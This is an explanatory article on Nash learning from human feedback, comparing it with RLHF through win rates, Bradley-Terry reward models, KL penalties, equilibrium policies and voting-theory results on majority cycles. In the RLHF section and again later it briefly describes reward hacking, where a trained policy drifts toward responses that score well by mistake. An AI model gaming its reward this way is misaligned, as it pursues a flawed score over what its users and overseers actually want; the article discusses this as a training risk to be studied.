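# Nash learning from human feedback: randomised policies from pairwise comparisons and their welfare guarantee

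## How language models are trained from pairwise comparisons

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF turns the choices into one score per response and trains the model to produce responses that score highly. NLHF uses no such score and aims for an equilibrium policy, a way of responding that people across the population choose, on average, at least half the time when it is compared with any other. The two methods start from the same kind of data and share most of their vocabulary, but they differ mainly when people disagree about which response is better.

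A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, such as a question or the conversation so far, and a response is the text the model returns. The model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a policy, written π, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. If people ask for a cat's name and the policy gives "Miso" probability 0.7 and "Pepper" 0.3, about seven in ten of them will get Miso.

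### Choosing between two responses

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then usually on answers that people have written as demonstrations. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a further stage follows because good demonstrations are expensive and there is rarely one correct answer for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Most people also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

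The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A participant asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison used for training contains the prompt, the preferred response and the other response, but not how much better the preferred response was.

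Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two 2011 papers that inferred a learning agent's objective from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Early work applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. The best-known application to a general-purpose language model is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

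### Win rates and majority cycles

Such data can reveal a population's win rates. The win rate p(x ≻ y) is the probability that a randomly drawn user, shown responses x and y to the same prompt, chooses x. If ties are impossible, p(y ≻ x) is 1 − p(x ≻ y). Suppose the better-liked response had the same win rate in every pair in the InstructGPT data. Two random raters would then agree 72.6% of the time if that win rate were about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73.

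A 60% win rate for x may mean that three users in five firmly prefer x and the rest firmly prefer y, or that everyone slightly prefers x and chooses somewhat erratically. Both happen. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that traces disagreement between raters to ambiguous wording and differing values, and cites PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines how individual PRISM raters scored similar responses to similar prompts. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the prompts, but it is hard to treat such raters as free of error.

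Even without any error, a population can behave in a way that no sensible individual would. Take three raters and three responses, a, b and c:

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a | b | c |
| Rater 2 | b | c | a |
| Rater 3 | c | a | b |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, raters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and raters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each of these preferences has a win rate of 2/3, so the majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

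If majority preferences form a cycle, no method that gives each response one score can agree with all of them, because a would need a higher score than b, b a higher score than c, and c a higher score than a. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. They also simulated populations divided at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. That figure depends on treating every division of opinion as equally likely, and real opinions are probably more structured.

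### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Suppose that a user gets utility u(x) from response x, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the response serves that user. The model gives the probability that the user chooses x over y as

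σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at t = 0. The parameter β measures how reliably the user's choices follow their utilities. If x has utility 0.8, y has utility 0.5 and β is 5, the user chooses x with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to choose either one. At β = 20 the user chooses x more than 99% of the time, and as β grows further the probability of an error approaches zero.

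Users' choices depend only on the difference in utility between the two responses. A user who values them at 0.4 and 0.1 chooses each with the same probability as a user who values them at 0.9 and 0.6, although both responses serve the first user worse. Users make more errors when the two responses are nearly as good as each other, so how often they choose one over the other gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. If users never made errors, their choices would show only which response they preferred.

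Standard RLHF applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the whole pool of raters, as if all the comparisons came from one person with a single set of utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user. They instead assume that each real user has separate utilities and follows the Bradley-Terry model individually, which is a much weaker assumption. A mixture of such users may not behave like any single user. Suppose each of the three raters above gets utility 1 from their favourite response, 0.5 from the second and 0 from the last, and β is 5. The raters' errors shrink each majority from 67% to about 62%, but the cycle survives, and no single set of utilities can reproduce it.

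### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has two steps once the comparisons are in hand. In step one, developers fit a score r(x), usually called a reward, to each response. They look for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible under a single Bradley-Terry model, with r(x) − r(y) in the place of β(u(x) − u(y)). In symbols, they maximise the sum of

log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

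over all the comparisons. If x and y are the only responses and x wins 70 comparisons out of 100, the best fit sets σ(r(x) − r(y)) to 0.7, which makes the gap between the scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 (logarithms here are natural). The data fix only this gap, since adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

A prompt has too many possible responses to score one at a time. Developers therefore train a neural network, the reward model, to predict the score from the text of the prompt and the response. It is typically a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such models predict the choices of new raters by leaving out one group of raters at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of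 the time. The drop is small, but all the raters came from one fairly small team.

In step two, developers adjust the policy so that its responses score highly. They start from a reference policy, written π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training, and they maximise

(average score of the responses from π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable in small steps. The second term of the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy, and λ sets its weight.

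The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a fitted estimate, reasonably accurate on responses like those the raters compared and unreliable elsewhere. Without the penalty, a policy trained to maximise the score can drift towards odd responses that score well by mistake, which is called reward hacking. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also helps to keep responses varied, where the policy might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring ones.

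The quantity KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt it is the sum, over all responses x, of

π(x) · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that the reference policy produces equally often. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if nothing changes, and log 2, about 0.69, if the policy stops producing one of the responses. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes its value, here to 0.51. The divergence is larger when the policy moves towards responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reference policy produces a response only 1% of the time, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence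 of log 100, about 4.6. If the reference policy never produces the response, the divergence is infinite. Preference training of this kind can therefore only shift probability among responses the model might already write.

With the penalty, the best policy makes π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ). In the example with 70 wins out of 100, suppose again that the reference policy produces both responses equally often. The best policy then gives x a probability of 70% at λ = 1, the same as its win rate, about 90% at λ = 0.39, and above 99.9% at λ = 0.1. A light penalty can thus make the model almost always produce a response that only a moderate majority of raters preferred.

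Some analyses keep the policy close to the reference with a cap instead of a penalty, allowing any policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most a budget τ. Gölz and colleagues do this to compare training methods on equal terms.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't use a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the scores in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons.

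### Whose preferences?

RLHF clearly made language models more useful. The raters of Ouyang and colleagues preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The model had learned the preferences of these raters, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Most comparisons were each labelled by a single rater to save money. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and suggested that following the average rater may be wrong where a text mainly affects a minority.

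More raters and better instructions would reduce error and make the raters more representative of the model's users, but they would not make those users agree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward goes beyond statistical estimation and combines their conflicting judgements into one, as a voting rule does, whether or not the developers see it that way. Any training method that produces a single policy has to combine these judgements somehow, so the question behind NLHF is what one model should do when its users disagree.

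## The preference game and its equilibrium policy

In a majority cycle, every response loses to some other response, so a policy that always gives the same response can be beaten. Munos and colleagues therefore let the policy randomise, and they describe the search for an unbeaten policy in NLHF as a game that always has a solution.

### The game

In the preference game, two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. Call the policies π and π′. For a given prompt, π draws a response x, π′ draws a response y, and a randomly drawn user chooses between them. The win rate of π against π′ is therefore

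p(π ≻ π′) = the sum, over all x and y, of π(x) · π′(y) · p(x ≻ y).

If there are many prompts, p(π ≻ π′) is the average over them of the probability that a response from π is preferred to one from π′. The player who chose π receives p(π ≻ π′), and the other player receives p(π′ ≻ π) = 1 − p(π ≻ π′), so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Many papers use the margin M(π, π′) = 2p(π ≻ π′) − 1 as the payoff instead, so that the two players' payoffs add up to zero. This doesn't change which policies are good choices.

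Suppose each of the three raters whose rankings formed a cycle represents a group of users. The first group, 25% of users, ranks the responses a > b > c, the second, 40%, ranks them b > c > a, and the third, 35%, ranks them c > a > b. Nobody makes errors. The table gives the win rate of the response in each row.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| b | 40% | 50% | 65% |
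| c | 75% | 35% | 50% |

If a player always picks the same response, the opponent can pick one that wins more than half the time. Response c beats a 75% of the time, b beats c 65% of the time, and a beats b 60% of the time. A single response can therefore guarantee a win rate of at most 40%, which b achieves.

### Why an equilibrium policy exists

Randomising raises the guarantee to 50%. The game is symmetric because both players choose from the same policies and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Any policy ties with itself, so p(π ≻ π) = 1/2. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent might have chosen the same one. A player who knew the opponent's policy in advance could get at least 1/2 by copying it. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) uses the same copying argument for symmetric games in general.

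A player could still do better by choosing second than by choosing first. In the example, a player limited to single responses can guarantee 40% when choosing first and 60% when choosing second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that these two guarantees are equal in games with finitely many options, provided that the players may randomise. The shared amount is called the value of the game. Here the guarantee is at most 1/2 when choosing first and at least 1/2 when choosing second, so both must be exactly 1/2.

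There is therefore a policy π* with a win rate of at least 1/2 against every rival. It is a solution of

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of p(π ≻ π′),

or in words, a policy with the best possible worst-case win rate. If both players choose π*, neither can gain by switching, which is what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium and where NLHF gets its name. To check that a policy is an equilibrium policy, it is enough to test it against single responses. A rival's win rate is a weighted average of the win rates of its responses, so if no single response wins more than half the time, no mixture of them does either.

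The guarantee holds on average over users and the model's random draws. An individual user may still dislike the response, and a particular draw may lose to another response. The proof also assumes that players can choose any policy. The theorem applies if responses have a maximum length, because their number is then finite. However, a neural network of fixed size cannot represent every policy, and it may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent individually. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) therefore defines the equilibrium relative to a class of permitted policies. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that this class contains every mixture of its members, which real networks satisfy only approximately.

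### The weights in a three-way cycle

In a cycle of three responses, a short calculation gives the equilibrium exactly. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so that M(a,b), M(b,c) and M(c,a) are all positive. Let the policy produce the responses with probabilities q(a), q(b) and q(c). The average margins of the three possible single-response rivals against this policy are:

- for a rival that always plays a, M(a,b) · q(b) − M(c,a) · q(c)
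- for a rival that always plays b, M(b,c) · q(c) − M(a,b) · q(a)
- for a rival that always plays c, M(c,a) · q(a) − M(b,c) · q(b)

At equilibrium, none of these margins can be positive. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the policy's margin against itself, which is zero, so every response the policy uses must have a margin of zero. The policy must also use all three responses. If it left out a, then a rival playing b would gain whenever the policy played c, so the policy would have to play b every time, but a rival playing a would then beat it. The same reasoning rules out omitting b or c.

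Setting the three margins to zero gives

q(a) : q(b) : q(c) = M(b,c) : M(c,a) : M(a,b).

The equilibrium policy plays each response with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example, a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.3 and c beats a by 0.5, so the policy plays a 30% of the time, b 50% and c 20%. A rival that always plays c has an average margin of 0.5 · 0.3 − 0.3 · 0.5 = 0, and rivals that always play a or b also average zero. The method extends to longer lists of responses. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* (2018) notes that any probabilities that bring every option's average margin to zero are optimal in a symmetric zero-sum game.

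A response that more users like best can get less weight in this policy. Response c is the favourite of 35% of users but gets only 20% of the weight, while a is the favourite of 25% and gets 30%. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors if rock earns extra for beating scissors. Rock becomes more tempting, so a careful player plays more paper. Here c beats a by a wide margin, so the policy plays b, which beats c, half the time.

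### Three types of user

Munos and colleagues use such a cycle to argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a fitted reward does. Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and three types of user. Each type has a firm preference in one pair and chooses at random in the other two. ε is small and can be positive or negative.

| Type | Firm preference | Share of users | Share if ε = 0.1 |
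|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₂ over y₁ | 1/3 − ε | 23.3% |
| 2 | y₁ over y₃ | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% |
| 3 | y₃ over y₂ | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% |

Random choices add nothing to a margin, so the margin in each pair equals the share of the type that cares about it. The rule for three-way cycles then gives the equilibrium directly. The weight of y₁ is the margin between y₂ and y₃, and so on, which makes the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃

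(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, the policy produces y₁ and y₂ 38.3% of the time each and y₃ 23.3% of the time. No single response beats this policy on average. A rival that always plays y₁ loses to y₂ by 0.233 and beats y₃ by 0.383, so its average margin is −0.233 · 0.383 + 0.383 · 0.233 = 0. The average margin is also 0 for y₂ (0.233 · 0.383 − 0.383 · 0.233) and y₃ (−0.383 · 0.383 + 0.383 · 0.383).

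Now suppose developers fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to the same users, comparing all pairs equally often. The response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. At ε = 0.1 the margins of y₁ add up to 0.15, those of y₃ to zero and those of y₂ to −0.15. A policy that maximises the score always produces y₁, even though 61.7% of users choose y₂ over it. At ε = −0.1 the signs are reversed and the policy always produces y₂. This policy switches as soon as ε crosses zero, whereas moving ε from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the equilibrium probabilities by at most 0.02.

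The example is good evidence that the equilibrium is more stable, but it is less convincing about diversity. At ε = 0.1, type 3 makes up 38.3% of users, but the policy produces y₃, which they favour over y₂, only 23.3% of the time. It produces y₂ 38.3% of the time, even though type 1 is the smallest group. The users are also rather artificial. Someone who is indifferent between y₁ and y₃ and between y₁ and y₂ ought to be indifferent between y₂ and y₃, so no set of utilities fits any of the three types. Cycles can arise without such users, however, since the groups behind a, b and c all had ordinary rankings.

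### The pairwise preference model

Developers cannot ask people about every pair of responses, so they need to estimate win rates. NLHF does this with a pairwise preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model is a neural network that takes the prompt and two responses and estimates p(x ≻ y). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents the method as first fitting this model to the comparisons and then finding the equilibrium of the game it defines.

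Munos and colleagues started from a language model, with a prompt that told it to act as an expert rater and say which of two summaries was better. They then trained it on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries, adjusting it to maximise the sum of

log p(winner ≻ loser).

On test comparisons with high-confidence human ratings, the best version agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size (three billion parameters). This small difference does not show that preferences among the summaries were cyclic, since reading both texts side by side may make them easier to compare.

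*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a pairwise model reduces to the Bradley-Terry reward model if it may depend only on the difference between two separate scores. Without that restriction, it can represent cyclic preferences. The game requires the estimates for x against y and for y against x to add up to one. A network that reads the responses in order may not satisfy this by itself, but developers can enforce it by combining the network's outputs for both orders.

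The two kinds of model also respond differently to the choice of pairs in the data. For a single pair, x and y, the estimate that makes the observed choices most probable is the fraction of people who chose x. A sufficiently flexible pairwise model can match this fraction for every pair separately, so with plentiful data it doesn't matter how often each pair appears. A reward model has only one score per response, and if the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly, no set of scores can match every pair. The fit then gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, and that the scores change when the mix of responses changes.

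In the cycle of a, b and c, the fitted reward is highest for c if the compared responses are drawn equally from all three. If a makes up less than 30% of the draws and b and c share the rest equally, it is highest for b, even though users' preferences haven't changed. The equilibrium policy depends only on the three win rates, so it stays at 30%, 50% and 20% in both cases. This is useful when developers train in several rounds, because each new policy produces a different mix of responses. Munos and colleagues expect that a preference model can be kept and extended from round to round, whereas a reward model would have to be learned again.

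All this assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. With limited data, a preference model will be less accurate on pairs that are rare in its training data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, study the same game as a way to compare AI models, using records in which people saw only some of the candidates. They show that the obvious way of estimating the margins can be biased, and that the errors carry over into the equilibrium. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) adds that general preference models, like reward models, are still open to reward hacking.

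### The game with a KL penalty

For much the same reasons as in RLHF, Munos and colleagues charge each player for moving away from the reference policy. The player who chooses π now receives

p(π ≻ π′) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

and the other player receives one minus this amount. The game is still symmetric and a policy still gets 1/2 against itself, so the copying argument works as before. A more general minimax theorem, proved by Maurice Sion in 1958, covers the curved payoffs that the penalty creates and guarantees an equilibrium.

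The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique, which it may not be without the penalty. If exactly half of users prefer x and half prefer y, every policy over the two ties with every other, so all of them are equilibrium policies. Adding the penalty leaves the reference policy as the only equilibrium policy.

There can be only one equilibrium policy. Suppose there were two, π₁ and π₂. Each guarantees a score of at least 1/2, so both score exactly 1/2 against π₂. An even mixture of the two has a win rate against π₂ halfway between theirs, but its KL penalty is strictly less than the average of theirs. The mixture would therefore score more than 1/2 against π₂, which contradicts the assumption that π₂ is an equilibrium policy.

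The unique equilibrium policy makes π*(x) proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(p(x ≻ π*)/λ),

where p(x ≻ π*) is the win rate of x against the policy itself. This is the formula for the best policy in RLHF with the win rate in place of the reward. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula does not give the answer directly, and training algorithms have to approach it step by step. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who choose better options more often but not always.

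Suppose a prompt has two responses, x and y, x wins 70% of comparisons between them, and the reference policy produces both equally often. The win rate of x is 0.2 higher than that of y against any policy. The equilibrium policy therefore produces x with probability σ(0.2/λ), which is 88% at λ = 0.1 and above 99% at λ = 0.04. In RLHF, the same data gave x a probability of more than 99.9% at λ = 0.1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 while fitted rewards can span a much wider range, so a given λ usually keeps the policy closer to the reference in NLHF than in RLHF. Munos and colleagues used λ = 0.008 for NLHF and 0.05 for RLHF when they compared trained models.

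A rival can beat the penalised equilibrium policy π* if the penalty is not counted. At λ = 0.1, π* produces x 88% of the time, and a policy that always produces x wins against it 52.4% of the time. But rearranging the payoff shows that π* wins at least half the time against any policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than its own. So π* is also an equilibrium policy of the game with a cap instead of a penalty, if the KL budget τ equals the divergence of π*, here about 0.33.

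If one Bradley-Terry model describes the whole population and there is no penalty or other restriction, RLHF and NLHF agree. The response with the highest reward beats all the others, and both methods yield a policy that always produces it. Munos and colleagues show that restricting the policy can make the methods disagree even then. In their example, a weak response has a score of 0, a middling one log 2 and a strong one log 9, and a policy must produce the weak response exactly twice as often as the strong one. Mixing the weak and strong responses gives an average score of 0.73, and always producing the middling one gives 0.69, so reward maximisation selects the mixture. Users choose the middling response over the mixture 50.5% of the time, so the preference game selects the middling response. This small disagreement arises because the average score reflects the size of the strong response's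 lead, while the win rate reflects only how often it wins; it does not depend on cycles or poor data. A heavy KL penalty can have nearly the same effect as the restriction.

### Origins in machine learning

The equilibrium came into machine learning through work on search engines. A search engine can show a user a blend of two rankings of web pages and observe which one the user seems to prefer, but getting a reliable score for either ranking alone is harder. The dueling bandits problem, which dates from 2009, models this situation. A learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most early work assumed a Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other.

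Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped that assumption. They looked for a probability distribution over actions that wins at least half the time against every action, and called it a von Neumann winner. This is the same as an equilibrium policy, and voting theorists had already studied it as a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always chooses it. They also let the best action depend on a context, such as information about the user, by treating each whole policy as one action in a much larger game. In a language model, the prompt is the context.

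Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extended the von Neumann winner to multi-step tasks, where people compare whole sequences of actions. They set up a game in which two players act in separate copies of the task and are rewarded according to which sequence people prefer. Existing algorithms for two-player games can then find the von Neumann winner under certain conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues credit this paper with the first study of the learning problem that Munos and colleagues later studied with a KL penalty.

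Swamy and colleagues call the same policy a minimax winner and prove that training a single policy against itself can find it. They also prove that RLHF and DPO can fail to find it, using three options with equilibrium probabilities (q, q, 1 − 2q), where q lies between 1/3 and 1/2. A policy that maximises a reward can only put all its probability on one option or split it evenly between two or among all three, so it never matches these probabilities. The example of Munos and colleagues, with its three types of user, is such a case whenever ε is between 0 and 1/3.

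Swamy and colleagues combined three populations in varying proportions. Each population had consistent preferences over three options, but the combined preferences formed cycles. Their self-play method came very close to the exact equilibrium each time, while training on a reward model typically ended with a policy that nearly always chose one option. They did not test language models, but *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) later adopted the von Neumann winner as a training goal for them.

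## When the equilibrium randomises, and what voting theory says about it

Voting theorists studied the preference game long before anyone used it to train language models. They worked out when its equilibrium puts all the probability on one option, when it spreads probability over several, and which principles of fair voting it satisfies. These results help in judging the common claim that NLHF preserves the diversity of users' preferences.

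### The maximal lottery

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. In an election where we know only the margin M(x,y) between each pair of candidates, a maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the candidates whose average margin against any other distribution is never negative. With responses in place of candidates, this defines an equilibrium policy for one prompt, as long as there is no KL penalty or cap. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for responses up to any fixed length, including when users are indifferent between two responses.

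Kreweras's version used less information than NLHF does. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that it used only the winner of each pair, not the margin. In the cycle of a, b and c, Kreweras's lottery gives each response a probability of one third, whereas the version that uses margins gives them 30%, 50% and 20%, the same as the equilibrium policy. The lottery that uses margins is unique whenever the number of voters is odd and each voter has a strict ranking.

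### A narrow majority gets everything

Suppose there are only two responses, and 51% of users prefer x while 49% prefer y. If a policy ever produces y, a second policy that always produces x will beat it on average, because the second policy ties when the first produces x and wins 51% of the time when the first produces y. The only equilibrium policy therefore always produces x, and the 49% never get the response they prefer. For the same reason, a Condorcet winner in a longer list of responses gets all the probability, however small its leads.

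This is hard to reconcile with the view of Munos and colleagues that the equilibrium is more aligned with the diversity of human preferences than the best policy under a reward. In their example, the policy mixes only because the preferences of three types of user form a cycle. Two opposed camps choosing between two responses cannot form a cycle. Munos and colleagues also value the equilibrium for changing smoothly as the mix of users changes, but with two camps it jumps. If 2% of users change their minds, so that the share preferring x falls from 51% to 49%, the policy switches from always producing x to always producing y, as a policy that maximises a fitted reward would.

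The winner may also be a response that hardly anyone ranks first. Suppose 49% of users rank x first, z second and y last, another 49% rank y first, z second and x last, and the remaining 2% rank z first. Then z beats both x and y by 51 to 49. This compromise may well be the best answer to give two hostile camps, but the policy produces it every time and never produces x or y.

With two responses, the obvious alternative is to produce each as often as users prefer it, here 51% and 49% of the time. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, describe majority rule and this proportional lottery as two natural extremes, and cite a 1977 comparison in which majority rule satisfied voters better on average. For example, if 70% of users prefer x, always producing x gives 70% of users the response they prefer, while the proportional lottery does so for only 58% on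 average (0.7² + 0.3²). The case for sometimes producing the minority's preferred response therefore rests on fairness, or on the minority caring more, and pairwise choices give little information about how much people care.

How much the smaller camp loses over time depends on whether its members change from prompt to prompt. If they do, most users will be in the majority on many prompts. If the same people make up the 49% every time, the policy never gives them the response they prefer.

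### When the policy has to mix

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the equilibrium policy randomises if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A randomised equilibrium must use at least three responses, because a policy that mixed only two would lose to one that always produced the preferred response of the two.

Mixing therefore requires a majority cycle, but a cycle is not enough. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote, so the policy always produces the fourth.

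More generally, the responses fall into tiers. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a group connected by a cycle. The equilibrium policy uses only responses from the top tier, which voting theorists call the Smith set, but it may not use all of them. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in one large cycle, where the policy produces three of them, each a third of the time, and never produces the fourth. The fourth beats one of the others by two to one, but it wins only four-ninths of the time against the mixture.

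These properties depend surprisingly little on the exact payoffs in the game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate with an arbitrary function of it. A Condorcet winner still gets all the probability if the payoff for a losing pair is always lower than for a tie and the payoff for a winning pair is always at least as high as for a tie. This is reassuring because a trained preference model never gets the win rates exactly right. The equilibrium still puts all the probability on the Condorcet winner if the model gets the winner of each pair right and treats a response compared with itself as a tie.

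Shi and colleagues show that, for payoff functions continuous at one half, keeping the policy inside the Smith set also requires the payoffs for x against y and for y against x to add up to twice the payoff for a tie. They note that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this, so the trained policy may produce responses from outside the Smith set.

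They also ask whether a different payoff could make the equilibrium match a chosen target, such as a policy that reflects how support divides between the responses. They prove that no smooth function of the win rates can guarantee this, even if one Bradley-Terry model describes the whole population. Developers who want to give the 49% their share cannot do so by adjusting the game's payoffs alone.

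### Randomness from the KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the policy randomises even when the preferences contain no cycle. Its formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a positive factor, so every response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability.

With the same 51 to 49 split, the win rate of x against any policy is 0.01 higher than that of y. If the reference policy produces x and y equally often, the equilibrium policy therefore produces x with probability σ(0.01/λ). This probability is 52.5% at λ = 0.1 and 78% at λ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues used, so the 49% who prefer y now get it some of the time.

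But how much they get depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference policy produces x only 10% of the time, the trained policy at λ = 0.008 produces it 28% of the time, although most users prefer it. The penalty also keeps some responses that nobody prefers. If every user prefers x to y and the reference policy produces both equally often, the trained policy at λ = 0.1 still produces y 0.7% of the time. Varied responses from a trained model are therefore not evidence of a majority cycle, or even of disagreement among users.

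### How common are majority cycles?

Cycles are the only reason for the policy to mix when there is no penalty, so it matters how often they occur. Liu and colleagues argue that they are almost unavoidable. In their model, each of m raters ranks n responses from the top down, choosing the next response with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely. If there are at least three raters and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle is at least

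1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches certainty very quickly as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n with three raters and as 1/n with any even number of raters. It still falls to zero if somewhat less than half of the raters have arbitrary rankings.

This model is a poor guide to a large population. A random rater in it prefers x to y with probability equal to the weight of x divided by the combined weight of x and y, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The population's win rates therefore contain no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem appear because a few raters judge a huge number of responses. Suppose one response has twice the weight of each of the others. With 1,001 raters and a billion responses, the probability that it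 loses to at least one of the others is less than one in a trillion. NLHF is meant to use the win rates of a population, so cycles of this kind are mostly sampling error.

The model also treats responses as unrelated, so a rater who loves one answer may rank a close paraphrase of it near the bottom. And it assumes that the best response's weight is at most a fixed multiple of the worst's, which is implausible when most possible responses are gibberish.

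Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of its elections, although the share was only 37% for a set of city rankings. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles are probably not widespread. But elections have few candidates, and in one simulation that Brandl and colleagues describe, with 15 voters and a standard model of political opinion, the probability of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that close contests also make cycles more likely when each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. A language model can write any number of responses of similar quality, so cycles may be more common among responses than among candidates in elections.

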